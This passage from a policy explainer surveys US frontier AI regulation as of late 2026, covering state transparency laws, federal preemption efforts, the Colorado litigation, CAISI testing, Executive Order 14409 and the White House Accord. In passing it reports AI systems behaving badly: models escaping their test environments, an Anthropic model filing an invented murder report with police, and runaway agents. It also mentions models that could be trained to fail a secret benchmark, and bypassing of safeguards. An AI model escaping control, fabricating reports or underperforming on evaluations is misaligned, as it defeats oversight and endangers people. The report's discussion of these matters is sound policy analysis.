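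Under SB 53, the framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to cover frontier models, not everything a frontier developer makes. A company could be a large frontier developer because of a model from 2025, and not have to publish a transparency report for a more capable model it releases in 2027, if that model isn't a frontier model. If the newer model escaped the company's control and injured someone, SB 53 would encourage but not require the company to report it to the state. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, since its framework would apply to "each frontier model".

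California's SB 53 closes this gap for whistleblowers. Its whistleblower section defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size, so it protects a safety employee at a frontier developer who warns about a model below the threshold.

The immediate effect may be small, because leading developers usually publish safety reports on their main models anyway. But the laws exist partly so that the public does not have to rely on voluntary reports. Outsiders also have trouble telling which reports are voluntary, because the transparency report does not have to state how much compute a model took, and McCandlish's comment suggests that outside estimates can be badly wrong.

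### Regulating companies instead of models

One response is entity-based regulation, in which the law targets the company. A law could identify the developers that spend the most on advanced AI and apply its duties to all of their most capable models, regardless of compute.

The main argument for company-level rules is that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves. Whether thieves can steal a model's weights depends on the company's security, and a company may use powerful models internally for months before it releases any of them. Rules for individual models address these risks poorly. They also work poorly when one model produces training data for the next and the developer keeps adding reinforcement learning to an old base model. A company-level rule would make it unnecessary to decide where one model ends and another begins. It would also be harder to avoid, since a developer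 can keep a training run just under 10^26 operations much more easily than it can hide billions of dollars of spending.

Kaplan's own proposals partly take this approach. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to combine tests of finished models with two measures that concern the company as a whole: checks on how much AI contributes to building new systems, and access for independent evaluators to laboratories' internal processes. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set shared limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its original training run. Kaplan objected that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on this measure but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have restricted the weaker model first.

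Company-level rules also have problems. A small company can make a dangerous model, especially if it distils one from a larger developer's system. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. A size test could also subject a bank or carmaker that spent heavily on ordinary AI tools to rules meant for frontier laboratories, unless the rules also included some test of the models themselves. And a company just below a revenue or spending threshold would have a reason to stay there.

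Spending and compute totals are also open to dispute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to count all the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. They want a definition that experts would mostly apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they would exclude some safety work and product development so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and prefer to count too much rather than too little. Their aim is to slow AI progress, but a law that used company totals to decide coverage would face the same difficulty in defining what to count.

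The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but it still covers only companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. A developer that spent $10 billion and kept every model below that threshold would not be covered. A combined test could avoid this by covering companies with either high spending or high measured capability. It would also cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model, but developers would be less certain before training whether the rules would apply to them.

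### Open-weight and foreign developers

California's and New York's laws do not exempt open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run the models. Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", so a developer that releases the weights of a frontier model must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access through a website. An open-weight developer with revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer.

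Some of the duties make less sense for models whose weights are public. A developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, which does not help once it has published them. It also cannot recall a downloaded model or force users to keep its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by listing the release of weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment.

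Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as covering any developer, including foreign ones, whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include every major frontier developer. This reading has the strongest support in New York, whose act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 does not specify its geographical reach, and California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, according to Cooley.

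Enforcing the rules abroad is harder. New York could sue a Chinese company with no office or assets in the United States, but it might never collect a fine. If the company only published its model's weights, people in New York could keep running the model on their own computers whatever the court decided. Many foreign and open-weight models may also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, in which case the rules would not apply to them.

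### How the thresholds can change

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify it. Any change to the definitions would require the legislature to amend the law.

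Starting in 2028, New York's AI office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act. The New York State Senate did not explicitly extend the office's rule-making power to the 10^26 or $500 million figures.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the thresholds could keep smaller companies out of the law as cheaper chips let more of them afford large training runs. But the official would also have to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and Kaplan says better algorithms are why capable models need less compute. If the official concluded that the compute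 threshold of 10^26 was too high to catch dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is much easier to change because it does not require a vote in Congress. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders may not find out when it changes.

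## Can the president override state AI laws?

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without a new act of Congress, mainly through Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. A year later, no court was known to have struck down a state AI law at the administration's request, and states were still passing new ones. But the order added to the pressure on Colorado to weaken its AI law.

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. He also objected to state laws that reach beyond the state's borders. A president generally cannot cancel a state law by himself, so Trump gave tasks to four agencies and relied mostly on powers they already had.

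| Task | Legal power behind it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: sue states | The government's ability to challenge state laws in court | Task force created in January; the department backed xAI in suits against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state laws | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on telecommunications policy | Missed its deadline of 11 March; no sign of a list since |
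| Commerce Department: withhold some broadband money | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f), on broadband grants | Missed its deadline of 11 March; depends on the list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard | The order names none | Not due until Commerce publishes its list |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | Section 5 of the FTC Act, on unfair and deceptive practices | Proposed in July; not final |

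### Lawsuits against the states

On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Her memo to staff, described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, listed possible grounds for a challenge: the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is illegal for some other reason.

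The task force has no new legal powers and still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force's position with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Congress has passed so few AI laws that state laws rarely contradict one, which leaves the Justice Department to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

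The Justice Department's two known interventions both supported Elon Musk's xAI. In April it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement of interest in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law. Such a statement gives the government's view without making it a party. The law banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

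On 4 September, the judge refused to block the Minnesota ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free speech claim was likely to succeed, and the company has appealed.

The Justice Department created another AI task force in November. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its job is to deal with people who misuse AI, not to challenge state laws.

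### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflict with the president's policy. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful answers and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 could belong in the second group because it requires developers to publish safety plans and test results. Officials could use the list to choose which states to sue and which to deny money, but the list itself would not invalidate any law.

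The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that only the Justice Department had met the order's 11 March deadline. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in the spring that Commerce had not published its evaluation. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast named the order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposal as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. This suggests no important list had appeared by then.

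The financial threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying to build networks. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable AI law could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period.

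Congress can attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold a small share of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions must be clear and relate to the purpose of the spending. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that Congress had exceeded its power by threatening to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funds, which pay for poorer people's health care.

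Congress wrote the conditions in both cases, whereas the BEAD condition comes from the president. States could argue that the executive branch has no power to add an AI condition to a broadband law, and that they had no warning of it when they accepted the programme. The administration's best answer is that the broadband law lets Commerce approve other uses of the funds that further the programme's goals. Trump also told Commerce to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband networks, probably to show that the condition relates to the purpose of the spending. However, requiring a safety report on a frontier model has no obvious effect on how quickly cable is laid.

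Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to sue if the administration withheld funds from his state. He argued in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that the president has no independent authority to punish states for laws he dislikes. The funding condition cannot take effect as written until the Commerce Department lists some state laws, though the threat alone could make legislators more cautious.

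The FCC's task also depends on the list, because its 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes it. The agency, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This part of the order most directly threatens the state frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. But the FCC would need to show that Congress has given it power over AI developers. Its main powers concern communication by wire and radio, which has little to do with a developer's plan for preventing catastrophic risks.

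### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In July, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which argues that this ban already overrides some state AI laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning.

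AI companies lead customers to believe, openly or by implication, that their systems try to answer questions accurately. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue an ideological aim instead therefore deceives its customers. Ordinary mistakes by the model are not deception, because the company did not intend them. In the FTC's view, trying to comply with state law is no defense for a secret distortion. If a state law requires the distortion, the company cannot obey both that law and the FTC Act, and the federal law prevails. This would be implied preemption, since the FTC Act does not expressly displace state AI laws.

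The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' answers. The agency is concerned that developers will adjust a model's output to avoid liability for discrimination without telling anyone.

A weakness of the theory is that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what its model is designed to do. A company in Colorado could comply with both laws by reducing bias in its model and explaining this clearly to users. The FTC would set a high standard for the explanation, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough. Even so, the laws would conflict only if the state also required secrecy.

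The FTC could fall back on the argument that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by making hidden distortion more likely. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier*, but in that case federal regulators had written a detailed plan for introducing airbags. Section 5 is a general ban on deception, and Congress did not write it with AI models in mind.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the agency is trying to get around Congress, which has considered blocking state AI laws but declined. It also argues that obeying a state law can't be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law, and people who apply for a job or a loan expect not to face discrimination. In EPIC's view, biased algorithms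 are more likely to violate Section 5 than the state laws against them are. It cites the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular.

EPIC's stronger point is about authority. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits, and a court could treat the FTC's view the same way. The point about consumers is less decisive because someone can expect a company to obey the law and still be misled if it secretly alters a factual answer.

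Groups that disagree about state regulation also objected. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its co-signatories argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, agreed with the FTC that state AI laws can threaten free speech but urged it not to stretch its powers.

Even if the FTC is right, its theory hardly affects the state frontier laws, because none of them requires developers to change any of their models' answers.

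### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the administration's main example of a harmful state law. It required companies that made or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The penalty could reach $20,000 per violation. The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, argued that many of these systems have built-in biases that produce discriminatory results for applicants.

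The law also worried many Colorado Democrats. Polis had reservations when he signed it, and KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other leading Democrats, including Weiser, persuaded the legislature to delay it. The start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and in March a group that Polis had convened proposed a narrower replacement.

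On 9 April xAI sued Weiser, who as attorney general was responsible for enforcing the law. The complaint quoted his own earlier doubts about it. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes four constitutional claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by making xAI change the output of its chatbot, Grok, and publish statements about bias.
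- It regulated work that took place entirely outside Colorado.
- Its key terms were too vague.
- It denied people equal protection, because it exempted different treatment intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April, making only the equal protection argument. It objected to the diversity exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional differences in how AI products affect people of different races and sexes. The executive order had put more emphasis on interstate commerce, but the department may have chosen equal protection because a 1964 civil rights statute allows the attorney general to join private equal protection suits about race or sex. According to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the request was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the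 order.

Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both xAI and Weiser. Weiser could not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it, and xAI did not have to make that request until Colorado had finished its rules or replaced the law. Legislators then had about two weeks left in their session, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

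Colorado legislators passed a replacement, SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law relies mainly on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October, and xAI's suit was still open that month (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The FTC has suggested that federal law may override the new law too, because the new law could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

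The federal government got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning in court, but its influence on the outcome is unclear. The National Law Review attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the administration. Yet Colorado's leaders had wanted to weaken the law before Trump signed his order, and Polis's group published its plan three weeks before xAI sued. Because no judge ruled on the constitutional claims, the case set no precedent for other states.

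Earlier in 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a frontier AI bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, so the order does not seem to have deterred him for long. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

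### Would the frontier laws survive a constitutional challenge?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court made it harder to use the dormant Commerce Clause against state laws in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Court ruled that this effect was not enough to invalidate the law, because California treated its own farmers the same way.

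The state frontier laws also treat local and outside developers alike, so *Ross* makes them easier to defend. Two arguments against them remain. One is that their burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* accepted that a court can strike down an even-handed law on that ground. The burden is fairly small for now. For example, a developer can satisfy all three incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. It would grow if many more states adopted different or conflicting rules.

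The other argument is that California's pork law regulated sales inside the state, while the frontier laws also cover developers' internal activities, which may take place entirely in another state. This argument is probably weaker against California's law than against New York's or Illinois's, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

Developers could also argue that the laws violate the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. Courts usually allow states to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. xAI is testing the limits of this rule by challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish general summaries of their training data.

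A trial judge refused to block AB 2013, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to reverse the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The company had argued in the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend the law as the equivalent of an ingredient label and note that it does not require companies to reveal source code or model weights.

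The appeals judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a ruling by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

A ruling for California would help protect SB 53 but might not settle every question about it. Much of what SB 53 requires is factual, such as a model's release date and test results, but an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion, and experts disagree about these risks. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because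 it thought this forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

A developer could make a similar argument about SB 53. California could answer that the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and wording, and that the danger of a model helping to build a weapon is closer to product safety than to politics. The incident reporting requirement is easier to defend, because the reports go to a state office and resemble those that many regulated businesses already file.

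No lawsuit over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had come to light by early December 2026. The developers with the clearest right to sue have little reason to. They already publish much of what the laws require, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring. The New York and Illinois laws had also not yet taken effect. If a state tries to fine a developer under one of these laws, it could still raise the same constitutional objections in its defence.

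## How does the federal government review new models?

None of the state laws gives officials time to examine a model before its developer releases it. The federal government tries to get that time through agreements with developers. Since 2024, developers have let a Commerce Department office test their models, and in August 2026 the White House finished a second, secret program for models that are unusually good at hacking. Six companies have also signed a pledge to control and audit their own models. No statute requires developers to take part in any of these arrangements.

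### Testing agreements with CAISI

The federal government's main civilian tester of new models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

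Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that normally refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, so the testers examine what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It can suggest improvements, but it has no power to block a release.

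In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and take down its May announcement, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same sources described a dispute over who should evaluate models, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted security officials to have more say.

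The administration has since renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November it still had no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the office more money and influence. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has changed its findings.

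### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The limited release let those organisations repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Section 3 of the order creates a government version of this staged release.

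The scheme starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's hacking ability. The order gave several agencies until 1 August to develop it and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, a large customer for the same products.

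A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to what the Federal Register text calls "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could use such models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

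Much press coverage describes the 30 days as the period before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, wrote of access "for 30 days prior to publication". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) is closer to the order's text, explaining that the government gets access before a narrower release to trusted partners.

Counting the 30 days back from the partner release instead of the public release can give the government access weeks earlier. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January, 61 days before the public. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, the government's access would start on 2 March, after the partners had the model. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. It also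 does not say what happens if a developer wants to skip the partner release and give a model to everyone at once.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Mondaq describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Breaking Defense argues that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is probably true once a model is on sale, because the NSA can then test it like any other customer, but section 3 gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model.

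The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought an agency had turned the scheme into a licence would have to sue under some other law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government was already influencing releases before the scheme was ready. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the administration's request, offered them only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports only that OpenAI shared the partners' details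 with the authorities.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to believe the government had a real say. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards broader availability. It argued that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

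*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted two weeks. No published rule determined when the review began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also reports that roughly 100 organisations had approval to access frontier models by August, and that nobody had published how they were chosen. This could distort competition as well as security policy. A bank with early access can fix its software before its rivals, and a small firm or university may never learn why it was left out.

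### The secret framework

The order's voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers share models, was due on 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was final and said the White House would discuss it with companies that week, but gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

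This goes further than the order, which required the benchmark to be classified but describes the framework only as voluntary. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports one of the few details to emerge, which is that CAISI has a role in the framework. The report, which relies on an unnamed White House official, also describes a plan to move three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

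Members of Congress also criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after several companies' models escaped their test environments over the summer, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

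The Accord describes four layers of control but originally set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
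| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These audits could begin more than a year before the mandatory ones in Illinois. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company could hire an auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies do not have to publish the results. Each company can choose its own auditor and testing method, so even published results might be hard to compare.

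Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. State law could make some of the promises legally binding sooner. If a large developer repeated them in the frontier AI framework that California requires, breaking them would violate SB 53.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors are not normally free to agree on how to develop their products. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

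### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

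Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter for the group, whose report would cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm excessive regulation could do. The group would also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

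The Force may already have tried to impose such a reporting duty. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, the Force told companies on 10 October to report cases of runaway AI agents immediately or face consequences. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and that the company had taken more than two months to inform the police. TRT Haber treats the demand as binding but doesn't cite a law that authorizes it. The Force is studying whether to create a general federal duty to report such incidents, which suggests that none exists yet.

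### How voluntary is the system?

A developer can legally decline to take part in any of these schemes, but the government has other ways to put pressure on those that refuse. Two weeks before the limited release of GPT-5.6, an export-control letter had led Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The government is also an important customer, and it helps choose who gets early access to covered models. OpenAI did not say that it agreed to the limits out of fear, but it knew about the suspension at its main rival. De Mooy argues that the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

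According to Ropes & Gray, a voluntary scheme can also become compulsory in practice if most developers take part, because participation starts to look like the normal standard of care. If a company skipped the review and its model then helped someone attack a hospital, the company would find its decision hard to defend to customers, investors or a jury.

The administration can fairly reply that a government always has some power over the companies it works with, and that this power doesn't make every request a threat. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in 2024, long before the export-control letter, and OpenAI later urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Developers also benefit from the government's classified knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, and they can tell customers that officials have examined a model.

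This defence works better for testing than for limits on release. A developer gives up some time and confidentiality in a CAISI evaluation but keeps control of its product. OpenAI made clear that it did not want the limits on GPT-5.6 to become permanent, and it accepted them just after the government had shown what other action it could take.

### Secrecy or published criteria?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, or to score just below the threshold. The tests might also reveal which weaknesses in American networks worry the NSA most, or how the agency attacks foreign ones. If officials can change the threshold without a public process, they can respond quickly when models improve. Developers also benefit from confidentiality, because reviewers may see details of a model's design and training data. The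 Congressional Research Service warns that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could make them a target for attackers.

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues that the review procedure should be public. In export controls, the government has long published the encryption strength or computer performance that triggered a rule while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy would like similar public criteria for AI, so that developers could predict before training ends whether their models will face review. Under this proposal, the government would also have to publish how it chooses trusted partners, give written reasons for its decisions, allow appeals, and release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took.

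Most of these proposals would reveal little to an attacker, and the arguments for a secret benchmark do not justify keeping the appeals process or the criteria for partners secret. The public screen is harder to design. As De Mooy acknowledges, more efficient algorithms weaken a compute threshold, and later training that takes little compute can get around it. A precise list of hacking skills would reveal part of the test.

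De Mooy's most demanding proposal would let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect developers from open-ended delays. But if the NSA found a serious danger on the 29th day, officials would have very little time to find a law that applied.

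## Can the federal government take a model off the market?

In practice, the federal government can take a model off the market, at least temporarily, although no federal statute gives officials a general power to recall an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law, which normally governs what leaves the country. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. The department withdrew its order after 18 days, and as of early December no court was known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

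### The 18-day shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary model reviews. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for that group.

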